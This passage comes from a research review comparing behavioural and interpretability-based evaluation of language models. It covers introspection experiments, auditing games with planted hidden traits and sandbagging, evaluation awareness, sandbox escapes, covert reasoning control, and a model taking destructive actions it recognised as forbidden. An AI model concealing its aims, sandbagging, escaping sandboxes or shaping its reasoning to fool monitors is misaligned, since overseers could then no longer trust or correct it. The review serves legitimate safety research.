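where Σ records how the numbers vary together. This probe reads the answer more accurately than the first number could alone. But adding *w* to the activations raises the first number and lowers the second, although in ordinary inputs they nearly always rise and fall together. Later layers may have no use for such a combination. Persona vectors are differences between averages, whereas Xun pushed along the weights of a probe, so success with one and failure with the other need not conflict.

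Xun concludes that probes can serve as sensors from the start of training but not as levers. Whether they work as sensors depends on what they are supposed to detect. At step 1,000, the largest model's probe identified the correct answer almost perfectly, while the model's own answers were close to guessing. An evaluator could have used the probe to learn what the prompt contained, but not to predict what the model would answer. Near-perfect scores so early in training also suggest that the correct answer may be easy to read from the prompt's wording. A classifier given only the text would test this.

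### Asking a model about an inserted concept

Self-reports are hard to check because nobody knows what state a model is in when it describes itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by inserting a known state into the model. For each of 50 words, he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might insert a "thought" into its activations, inserted the resulting vector on some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

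For a report to count as introspection in Lindsey's sense, it must be accurate and must change if the internal state changes. The model must not have inferred it from its own output. The model must also represent the state as its own, rather than simply becoming more likely to say a word such as "ocean". The experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition. Lindsey tried to meet it by asking whether there was an inserted thought, so that a model had to say yes before it named the concept.

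Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and correctly naming the concept on about 20% of trials when it was inserted at the most effective layer and strength. The released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If an evaluator inserted a concept on half of all trials, and the model answered "no" whenever it failed to detect and name the concept, a "yes" would be right at least 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03) ≈ 87% of the time. A "no" would be right only 1 / (1 + 0.80) ≈ 56% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

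Lindsey tested whether the inserted vectors made the model say yes more often. He inserted them before unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also tested whether the model was claiming to detect a thought so that it could mention the word. When he invited it to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18%.

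In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted "ocean" and the model denied having any inserted thought, then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Stronger insertions produced garbled text, as they did in the experiments on anger. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with an insertion and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of 50 answers seemed to refer to the inserted concept. Models trained only to predict text detected insertions no more often than they falsely reported them, so the ability seems to depend on later training.

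In another test, Lindsey forced the model to reply with an out-of-place word such as "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to say this. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended if he inserted the "bread" vector into its activations from before the reply. Its claim about its intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text. This also means that someone who can change a model's activations can make it give a false account of why it said something.

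A model's ability to report that something has been inserted may be separate from its ability to report what it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) grades the two separately, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that a model can detect an insertion without identifying its content. Lindsey's results with random vectors fit this view. Opus 4.1 reported these vectors on 9 of 100 trials, at a much greater strength, and the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern.

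A model can also deny having information that is present inside it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model of 32 billion weights. The model usually denied that this had happened. But when the researchers used the logit lens, which translates a layer's activity into predictions of the next word, they found clear signs of detection in the middle layers. These signs faded in the last few layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with a 0.6% rise in false alarms.

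The answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had inserted, up from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would require log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, so the increase is like narrowing the nine possibilities to about four instead of about six. As in the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, an internal measurement showed that the model could do more than its answers to the ordinary question indicated, and a better prompt brought out part of that missing ability.

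These experiments connect self-report to internal states much more firmly than a correlation could, but only for a narrow kind of report. The experimenter creates a brief, artificial state, and the model usually has information that someone may be tampering with it. The experiments don't show that a model is right when it calls itself cautious or helpful. In Contreras's comparison, such descriptions were almost unrelated to people's judgements of the models' replies.

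### Audits of planted traits

Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safeguards such as red-teaming are unreliable against a model that conceals its aims. Researchers can test this claim by building such a model and holding an auditing game, in which investigators look for a trait without knowing what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and trained it not to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

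Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is hard to detect from behaviour alone because a wrong answer looks the same whether a model can't or won't do better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to sandbag and a second team tried to identify them. The second team was not allowed to compare the suspect models with each other, because the game was meant to imitate an outside evaluation of a single model, but it could compare each with a weaker model known to be harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in this game.

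Human teams can play such a game only once, because they know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator that could start afresh each time. They planted 14 traits in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. Some copies learned their trait from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents about a fictitious model with the trait. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, either with example replies that didn't reveal the trait or with a method that also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 traits with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

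The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the planted trait. The investigator did 16 runs with each tool on each model.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Runs in which the investigator found the trait |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
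| Generating the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of a reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioural, although they require more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows. The five internal tools helped most on models trained on documents and on examples of discreet replies, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same training in discretion. When the training penalised confessions, the internal tools reduced success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

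Internal tools sometimes helped the investigator find traits that it missed with chat alone. On one model that opposed AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder that showed it features related to regulation and criticism of governments, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. With two of the behavioural tools, it succeeded in 15 runs each. Another model cheated at programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of such problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles instead of using the finding to make a testable prediction about the model's behaviour.

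The comparison was not quite even. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation-describing tool all used 50 general prompts chosen beforehand, while the best behavioural tools could generate new prompts from a hint the investigator gave them. A model that praises only Anthropic's researchers may have nothing unusual in its activations until a prompt involves one, just as the electric fish's filtering mechanism responded only to the right kind of signal. The investigator also never had an internal tool and one of the three best behavioural tools at the same time. The experiment therefore shows which tools were most useful individually, but not whether a combination would find traits that the best behavioural tool misses.

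### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

When researchers plant a trait in a model, they know what behaviour an investigator should find, but not the mechanism behind it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to flatter people, but they don't know which activations make it do so. An investigator who identifies the flattery therefore hasn't confirmed any account of the model's internals. The list of right answers is also incomplete, because Llama had quirks of its own before this training. If an investigator discovers one of them, the finding is real but counts as a miss.

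Planting a trait may leave traces that make it easier to find. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own training, and that a trait that arises by itself may be more diffuse. Such traces can help behavioural tools too. When the investigator made a model trained to favour its developers write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had been full of them. The investigator used this clue to find the trait in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another, though none of the internal tools helped. A model that acquired the trait gradually, through ordinary training on many subjects, might not produce that clue.

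Planted traits may also be harder to find than natural ones, because the researchers trained every model not to admit to its trait. A model that flatters users because people rewarded flattering answers would not usually have been trained to hide the habit, and an investigator could notice it in ordinary conversation. Even in the planted models, investigators reliably found flattery and self-promotion through chat alone.

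The results varied so much with how the traits were planted that nobody can safely extend them to natural traits. Having models continue raw text, with help from a second AI model, revealed more than 80% of the traits they had learned from documents, probably in part because they had been trained to produce such documents. On models that had learned their traits from conversations and had been penalised for confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which kind of planted model best represents the difficulty of auditing future systems, and recommend testing every tool on many kinds.

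## How developers, evaluators and researchers combine the two today

Developers about to release a model have no planted trait to check their methods against. Many publish their evidence in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. A system card shows which measurements the developer relied on and how it handled disagreements between them, so it helps show which of the four possible outcomes current practice resembles. The cards discussed here all come from Anthropic. Its researchers also ran some of the steering and introspection experiments described earlier, so these cards may contain more internal evidence than is typical.

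### What the safety conclusions rest on

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It also concludes that the model could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon but not a new kind, and that it is far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers. For these last two conclusions, Anthropic cites the model's performance on tests and the pace of its own research. Its most prominent claim about alignment is also based on behaviour. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on an automated behavioural audit, which puts Claude models through thousands of simulated scenarios and which Anthropic calls its most comprehensive alignment test.

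In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from three weeks earlier, the alignment assessment takes up about 49 pages. The behavioural audit fills about 18 of them. "White-box" analysis, which requires access to the model's internals, fills about four, under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through November's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 section by section, and there too the white-box analysis follows the audit. Page counts are a crude measure of influence, but this arrangement suggests that Anthropic reaches its verdict from behaviour and uses internal readings to decide how far to trust that verdict.

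In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic also raises its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". The reason was again behavioural, since incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain about its models.

Anthropic also assesses model welfare, which concerns how a model might be faring if it has states that matter morally. It relies on interviews, the emotions a model expresses and its choices between tasks. Mythos 5.1 rated its circumstances as mildly positive, and its ratings hardly varied between interviews. That consistency is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, as Contreras's comparison of self-descriptions with people's judgements showed. Mythos 5.1 often added that it might be answering positively only because of its training. An interviewer cannot tell whether this caveat is accurate, because training may have produced it too. Internal measurements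 would be especially useful here, but no heading in the card's welfare section refers to any.

Internal readings contributed more to the card for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A model that deletes a file may have misread its permissions, or it may have registered that deletion is forbidden and deleted the file anyway, and its behaviour alone would fit either explanation. Clearer instructions should help in the first case but may not in the second. An internal finding that changes how developers interpret an action is one sign of a linked division of labour.

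"Aware" is a strong word for such a finding, though. Features for rule-breaking could be active just because the conversation contains a rule and an action that breaks it, as they might be if the model were processing a crime novel. Researchers could test the stronger interpretation by suppressing those features during the task and checking whether this changed how often the model deleted forbidden files.

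### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural tests are useful only if a model acts in them roughly as it would elsewhere. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The model may write that a situation looks like a test, or the recognition may be visible only in its activations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will treat real users.

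In February 2026, Anthropic had conflicting evidence about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could recognise tests. The model mentioned that it might be in a test less often than its predecessor did, an apparent improvement. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's warning that other work confounded this result. "Additional internal and external analysis" suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. "Internal" may refer to in-house work rather than analysis of the model's internal states. In either case, Anthropic weakened a claim based on the model's words because of other evidence.

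Interpretability had a tentative role in that assessment. Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented" with sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) and attribution graphs (maps of which features influence which others on a given prompt). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November the company was drawing on interpretability research for Mythos 5.2, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and testing by outsiders.

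Anthropic now has an internal measure of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the interpretability readings show no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the awareness is unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or more mean the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, the highest figure among the four models cheema compares.

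The same model did very well on a behavioural test of whether it stays where its operators put it. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems) that it had deliberately weakened. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping.

| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
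|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Opus 5.5 is evidence against the explanation, suggested by the figures for the two Mythos models, that Mythos 5.2 escaped less often because it recognised more tests. Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1 but went outside the sandbox less than a sixth as often. The comparison is indirect, because the awareness scores and escape rates come from different tests. A model might recognise a leaky sandbox as a test much more easily than the average audit scenario.

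We can also estimate how much bad behaviour awareness could conceal in the audit. If *a* is the share of transcripts in which awareness shapes a choice, then

observed rate = *a* × (rate with awareness) + (1 − *a*) × (rate without awareness)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of all transcripts and, in the worst case, never does so when awareness shapes its choice. With *a* = 0.43, the misbehaviour rate without awareness is 2% / 0.57 ≈ 3.5%, less than twice the observed rate. This is reassuring only if the transcripts that score below 6 show how the model acts in real use. They may not, because the tools could miss some awareness, and the scenarios a model most easily recognises as tests may be those with the best opportunities for serious harm.

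The 43% also cannot confirm that activations and behaviour are linked, because a judge awards a 6 only after connecting a reading to an action. A fairer test would have one judge score the readings without seeing what the model did, and another score the actions without seeing the readings. It would also help to apply the procedure to conversations with real users. If 20% of those scored 6 or more, either the judge would be raising false alarms or the model would often be mistaking real use for a test.

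cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how common awareness is but gives little or no estimate of what it does to the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a good objection. Anthropic asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them. If a model did so perfectly, it could recognise every test and the results would still be valid. Another model might recognise only 5% of tests and misbehave in exactly the situations that resembled those tests but were real.

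Anthropic has a way to measure the effect. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how the company looked for unspoken awareness in the activations of an earlier Mythos model and then suppressed it to see what changed. The quantity of interest is

effect of awareness = misbehaviour with awareness suppressed − misbehaviour normally

Behavioural evaluators have no good substitute for this experiment. They can tell a model that the situation is real, but the model may treat that statement as part of the test.

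The experiment can still mislead. Suppose researchers find the direction for awareness by comparing activations in typical safety tests with activations in ordinary conversations. Safety tests often include a harmful request and ordinary conversations rarely do, so the direction might combine "this is a test" with "this is harmful", much as the probe for types of reasoning had learned to recognise the format of the problems. A model with that direction suppressed might misbehave more because it no longer detects the harm, even if recognising a test had never changed its behaviour. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing versions of the same harmful request with and without signs of a test, and by checking whether suppressing other directions to the same degree has a similar effect.

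### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating or deception. The text is an output rather than a view of the model's internals, so studying it is behavioural evaluation. Unlike an ordinary answer, the written reasoning can influence the result, because the model processes it again while composing what comes next. It can also omit things that influenced the result, as the experiment with hints by Turpin and colleagues showed.

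Written reasoning is less useful for monitoring if a model can control what appears in it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The evidence does seem weak, because a model may be able to hide something without being inclined to. Anthropic's monitoring of the model found no deliberate underperformance on tests and no long-term deception. However, if that monitoring relied partly on written reasoning, a model that was good at controlling its reasoning would be more likely to pass.

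Training can make the problem worse. The forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained Mythos and Opus 4.7 against their written reasoning, so the reasoning text could affect which outputs the training reinforced. This may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor without changing how the model decides what to do. The overview also reports that evaluation awareness rises during the later stages of training. Together, these effects could lead a model to write down fewer suspicions that it is being tested while it recognises more tests.

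After Opus 4.6, Mowshowitz similarly predicted that later Opus models would get better at recognising tests and mention it less. The evidence from the related Mythos line is mixed so far. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, so in this case its stated suspicion and Anthropic's internal measure moved in the same direction. Developers can only tell whether the two have diverged if they keep measuring both.

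### Research programmes on model internals

A company has to reach one decision about a model, so it has a reason to combine different kinds of evidence. Researchers outside companies have less need to do so, and those who study internals have different aims. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in the study of internals, which have different implications for behavioural evaluation.

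In pragmatic interpretability, researchers start with a safety problem and judge a method by performance on a proxy task, a measurable substitute for that problem. The proxy is often a change in behaviour, such as fewer harmful answers, so this approach could reduce internal methods to an aid to behavioural evaluation. In ambitious interpretability, researchers seek a complete account of how a model works. Such an account would also have to predict behaviour, but researchers could work on circuits for years before anyone could test those predictions.

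Two further orientations consider the model's history. Developmental interpretability studies how models learn, and interpretability across time looks for the causes of their behaviour. Both allow explanations based on training, like the one for GPT-4's letter-counting errors. In introspective interpretability, models interpret themselves. These self-reports are outputs, so Barez and colleagues discuss ways to validate them. The sixth orientation, automated interpretability, uses AI systems to make discoveries faster.

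Barez and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues (2026) among several works that argue for higher scientific standards in interpretability. These works call for reproducible, falsifiable claims and for interpretability that is more useful for evaluating models. If the field adopted these standards, researchers would have to justify an internal measurement in much the same way as a benchmark, but the two could still measure different constructs.

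*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that comes closer to treating behaviour and mechanism as a single subject. Its AI agents propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, check the result and revise the hypothesis if necessary. They investigate whether a behaviour exists, what mechanism underlies it and how to use that mechanism. They draw on a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a library of 32 methods.

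In one case study, Mechanist examined how models keep facts separate from other people's beliefs. Suppose a model has learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey, and a user says that James believes it is in Los Angeles. When questioned, the model may wrongly say that the final is in Los Angeles or that James believes it is in New Jersey. Mechanist found such errors in six model families, then looked for their source in Pythia-1B, a small open model. It focused on attention heads, the units that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

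Disabling one head reduced accuracy on questions about what someone else believes from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on questions about the real location, asked when the belief conflicted with it, stayed at 0.71. Disabling this head hardly changed the model's general ability to predict text. Disabling three other heads reduced accuracy on the real location from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the other person's belief to 1.00. Wang and colleagues call these "belief heads" and describe the result as a mechanism theory of belief. Their system, Mechanist, also used the finding to improve answers by classifying each question from the model's activations and strengthening the corresponding head.

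This is a good example of a behavioural puzzle leading to an internal finding and back to behaviour, but a simpler explanation fits much of the evidence. With the three heads disabled, a model that merely repeated the last place mentioned in the prompt would always answer "Los Angeles". It would be right about James's belief and wrong about the real location, which is close to what happened. On this account, the first head copies from the prompt and the other three retrieve what the model learned in training, and neither function has much to do with belief. However, if copying also caused the errors about the real location, disabling the first head should have reduced them, and there is little sign that it did. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with prompts that mention Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone, such as "James has a sister in Los Angeles".

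Wang and colleagues also combine two things in their definition of belief, which is "a model's internal representation or expressed acceptance of a proposition as true". When the two disagree, as they may in a model that deceives its users, researchers could use this definition to say both that the model believes a claim and that it doesn't. A shared vocabulary can therefore make the two kinds of evaluation look unified before anyone has shown that their constructs are the same.

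Another of Mechanist's case studies produced a behavioural finding. The system trained a model to give unsafe laboratory advice, collected its answers and discarded those that a filter judged unsafe. It then trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining answers. This second model gave unsafe replies to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 18.3% for a model trained on an ordinary model's answers. An automated workflow can evidently move between the two kinds of evaluation more freely than specialists tend to. Its conclusions may not deserve equal confidence in both areas, however, because people still have to decide what words like "belief" mean in its reports.

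Nobody seems to have published citation counts that would help show whether behavioural evaluators and interpretability researchers read each other's work, although similar counts informed the debate about the fate of cognitive science. Surveys and system cards that mention both approaches cannot replace such counts, because their writers set out to cover everything.

### Unequal access

The two kinds of evaluation are separate partly because researchers differ in what evidence they can obtain. Mechanist observed confusion about beliefs in GPT, Gemini and Claude as well as in open models, but it investigated how the mechanism develops only in Pythia and OLMo, whose developers released weights from throughout training. This does not show that the same attention heads, or similar ones, cause the errors in Claude. Outsiders can link behaviour to mechanism in small open models, but they have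 to guess whether the link holds in the systems most people use.

Even evaluators who work with a developer may have limited access. The research organisation METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Opus 5.5 over ten business days through an API, a channel for sending prompts and receiving outputs. METR wanted to know whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and testing it on difficult tasks was a reasonable way to find out. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment. It drafted its summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

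Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. Outside testers received different versions of the model, some with training to avoid harm and some without, from which they can learn more than from the public version. But for a closed model, the company that wants to sell it also produces the readings of evaluation awareness. An outsider who doubts the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 can criticise the definition, as cheema does, but cannot check the readings by running the same transcripts through the model. The company could give outsiders the access to do this, whereas no outsider could check the introspective reports that divided early psychologists.

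Outside evaluators' access may improve. In a 12 September essay calling for "pacing the frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

The effect of these pledges will depend on what the evaluators can do inside the company. If they can only examine transcripts and talk to staff, they will have better behavioural evidence, but the company will still control the evidence about the model's internal states. If they can also run experiments on the weights, they could repeat the measurement of evaluation awareness, apply it to ordinary conversations and suppress the awareness to see whether the model's conduct gets worse. They would also need the right to publish results that the company disputes. Otherwise,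 their behavioural findings could contradict the company's internal-state measurements without other researchers learning that one of the two needed correction.

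## Conditions for joining the two kinds of evaluation

Behavioural and internal measurements can correct each other only if researchers set up their studies so that a disagreement would mean something. Six conditions matter most:

1. Researchers define the construct independently of either method.
2. The measures on both sides are reliable.
3. Researchers state explicit linking hypotheses.
4. They try both methods on cases with a known right answer.
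5. They take both measurements on the same models and inputs.
6. Their findings outlast a change of model.

Many experiments meet two or three of these conditions, but it is hard to name one that meets all six.

### Defining the construct first

If a developer defines dishonesty as whatever raises the reading of a certain probe, the probe can't be wrong about dishonesty, and no behaviour could show that it is. If dishonesty is defined as a low score on an honesty benchmark, the benchmark can't be wrong either. A better definition might be that a model is dishonest when it asserts something it represents as false. This refers to an internal state but not to any particular way of measuring it, so a probe and a behavioural test could both turn out to measure dishonesty badly.

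The vocabulary of interpretability makes this step easy to skip. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that "feature" sometimes means a direction inside a network and sometimes what that direction stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the direction a vehicle and what it stands for its content. Anyone who labels a direction "the honesty feature" merges the two and assumes that the direction stands for honesty, which she should be testing.

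Researchers can't rely on finding the definition in the network either. They may find one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on how they set up a sparse autoencoder. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and would judge each division by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention. That seems sensible, but it increases the need for a definition from outside the network. If one autoencoder finds a "deception" feature and another splits it into bluffing and concealment, researchers need an existing definition of deception to decide which features to compare with a behavioural test.

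Two teams could test this condition by working from the same written definition of honesty, with one building a behavioural test and the other a probe, without seeing each other's examples. They would then do the same for a neighbouring trait such as politeness. As in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, the two measures of honesty should agree with each other better than the honesty probe agrees with the politeness probe. The truth of simple factual statements comes closest to meeting the condition because everyone can check the facts, though a model may still be mistaken about them. "Belief" is far from meeting it, since Wang and colleagues define the term as either an internal representation or an expressed acceptance.

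### Correcting one imperfect measure with another

In studies of people, unreliable tasks and scans made it hard to tell whether two measures disagreed or were just noisy. In language models, measures can look more reliable than they are. Contreras found that the models' questionnaire scores hardly changed when the questionnaire was repeated, but repetition is an easy test. Scores and truth directions both change when researchers reword the prompt, so a measure should count as reliable only if it stays stable under rewording. By that standard, the reliability condition is partly met for simple facts and poorly met for personality.

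Researchers may have two fairly reliable measures and still not know which to trust when the measures conflict. Physicists once had this problem with temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To show that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know how hot it was at each stage, which required a thermometer they could already trust.

People first judged temperature by bodily sensation. They trusted early instruments, in which air or a liquid visibly expanded, because the readings mostly rose when things felt hotter. Later they used the instruments to correct their sensations. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives a single reading, and we believe it over our hands. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration,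 in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the original.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This gave him a reason to prefer air thermometers without relying on any theory of how air or mercury expands.

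AI researchers could similarly begin with behaviour that people judge easily, such as clearly false statements about well-known facts, and train several probes on different subjects and wordings. If the probes agreed on new cases but contradicted a behavioural label, the researchers would have reason to re-examine the label. Villuri and colleagues did something similar with the small model that called every argument valid. The probe cast doubt on the behavioural test, and the output scores then cast doubt on the idea that the model was hiding knowledge.

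Regnault's check can't reveal a bias shared by every instrument of one type. If all the probes respond to how plausible a sentence sounds, they will agree with each other and still fail to measure truth.

### Linking hypotheses in the study of vision

The physiologist Giles Brindley set out a linking hypothesis for vision in *Physiology of the Retina and Visual Pathway*, first published in 1960. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, explain what it does and doesn't permit. Brindley proposed that if two stimuli cause indistinguishable signals to travel from the sense organs to the brain, the resulting sensations must be indistinguishable too. Colour matching is one example. In short:

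same signals → same sensation

different sensations → different signals

These two statements are logically equivalent, but neither can be reversed. Someone who has lost her colour vision to brain damage may see no difference between two lights that affect her cones quite differently, so her failure to tell them apart doesn't show that the signals were equal.

For a language model, Brindley's rule follows from arithmetic. If two prompts produced identical activations at every position in one layer, all later layers would compute the same thing, and the model would give the same next-word probabilities for both prompts. So if a model gives different probabilities for two prompts, their activations must differ in every layer. Researchers therefore learn little from finding that the activations differ. A useful linking hypothesis has to specify in advance which difference in the activations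 goes with the behaviour.

In 1984 the psychologist Davida Teller proposed roughly this form for such claims: people perceive X whenever neurons Y are in one of the states Z. Movshon (2013) quotes her proposal in *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*. An evaluator could write, for example, that Llama will answer "yes" to a question about a city whenever the truth probe at layer 14 reads above 0.5.

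The hypothesis that the model says "yes" whenever the probe reads high does not imply that it says "yes" *only* when the probe reads high. Suppose that in a trial with 1,000 questions, the probe reads above 0.5 on 500, and the model says "yes" to 480 of those and to 150 of the other 500. The hypothesis is right for 480/500 = 96% of the high readings, but only 480/630 ≈ 76% of the "yes" answers came with a high reading. Similarly, a deception probe misses nothing if it reads high whenever the model deceives, and it gives no false alarms if the model is deceiving whenever it reads high. A single figure for the probe's accuracy can hide which of these conditions is failing.

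Morgan and colleagues also explain why some behaviour is harder to link to internal states. Brindley distinguished Class A observations, about whether a person can tell two stimuli apart, from Class B observations, about how things look to her. His hypothesis covers only Class A. In one experiment, observers judged whether the middle of three blobs was above or below the line through the outer two. When the experimenters told them to answer "up" whenever they were unsure, the point at which they switched from "down" to "up" moved, just as it might under an illusion, but their precision stayed the same. A researcher who saw only the shift couldn't tell whether the blob looked higher or the observers had changed their rule for answering.

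An evaluator faces the same problem when a new system prompt makes a model endorse more false claims. The model may represent the claims differently, or it may just be more inclined to say "yes". Vision researchers have one way to address this: they ask people to compare two stimuli and mix the conditions, so that no simple guessing rule can produce the same results as a real change in perception. Evaluators could similarly ask a model which of two claims is true, varying the order and labels of the options.

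Teller and her colleague Edward Pugh also supposed that activity at one stage in the visual system, the "bridge locus", directly underlies perception. Movshon thinks this idea has become too vague to be useful. In 1991 anatomists knew of fewer than a third of the possible connections between visual areas, but they now know that at least two thirds exist, so information can travel by many routes. He considers the middle temporal area the strongest candidate in the cortex, but under some conditions people experience motion in a way that directly contradicts the pattern of activity there. Artificial neural networks also have redundant routes, so a hypothesis about one direction in one layer will probably hold only under certain conditions, which researchers should state.

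Researchers seldom meet this third condition in full. A persona vector implies a hypothesis, but they rarely say beforehand how often it must succeed. Xun came closer than most by registering predictions in advance.

### Two proposed standards for internal evidence

To test a linking hypothesis, researchers also need to know what kind of claim their experiment can support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step "ladder" of causal questions, with refusal as the example.

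| Kind of question | Study | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Check whether activations predict which prompts the model refuses | Researchers can read refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replace the activations and compare refusal rates | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works against new ways of evading the safeguards |
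| Counterfactual | Take one harmful request that the model obeyed and find a change that would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in that case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Evidence of the right kind may still fit several explanations. An autoencoder has one part, *r*, that turns activations *x* into features and another, *q*, that turns the features back into activations. If *a* is any reversible way of mixing the features, then

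*q*(*r*(*x*)) = (*q* ∘ *a*)((*a*⁻¹ ∘ *r*)(*x*))

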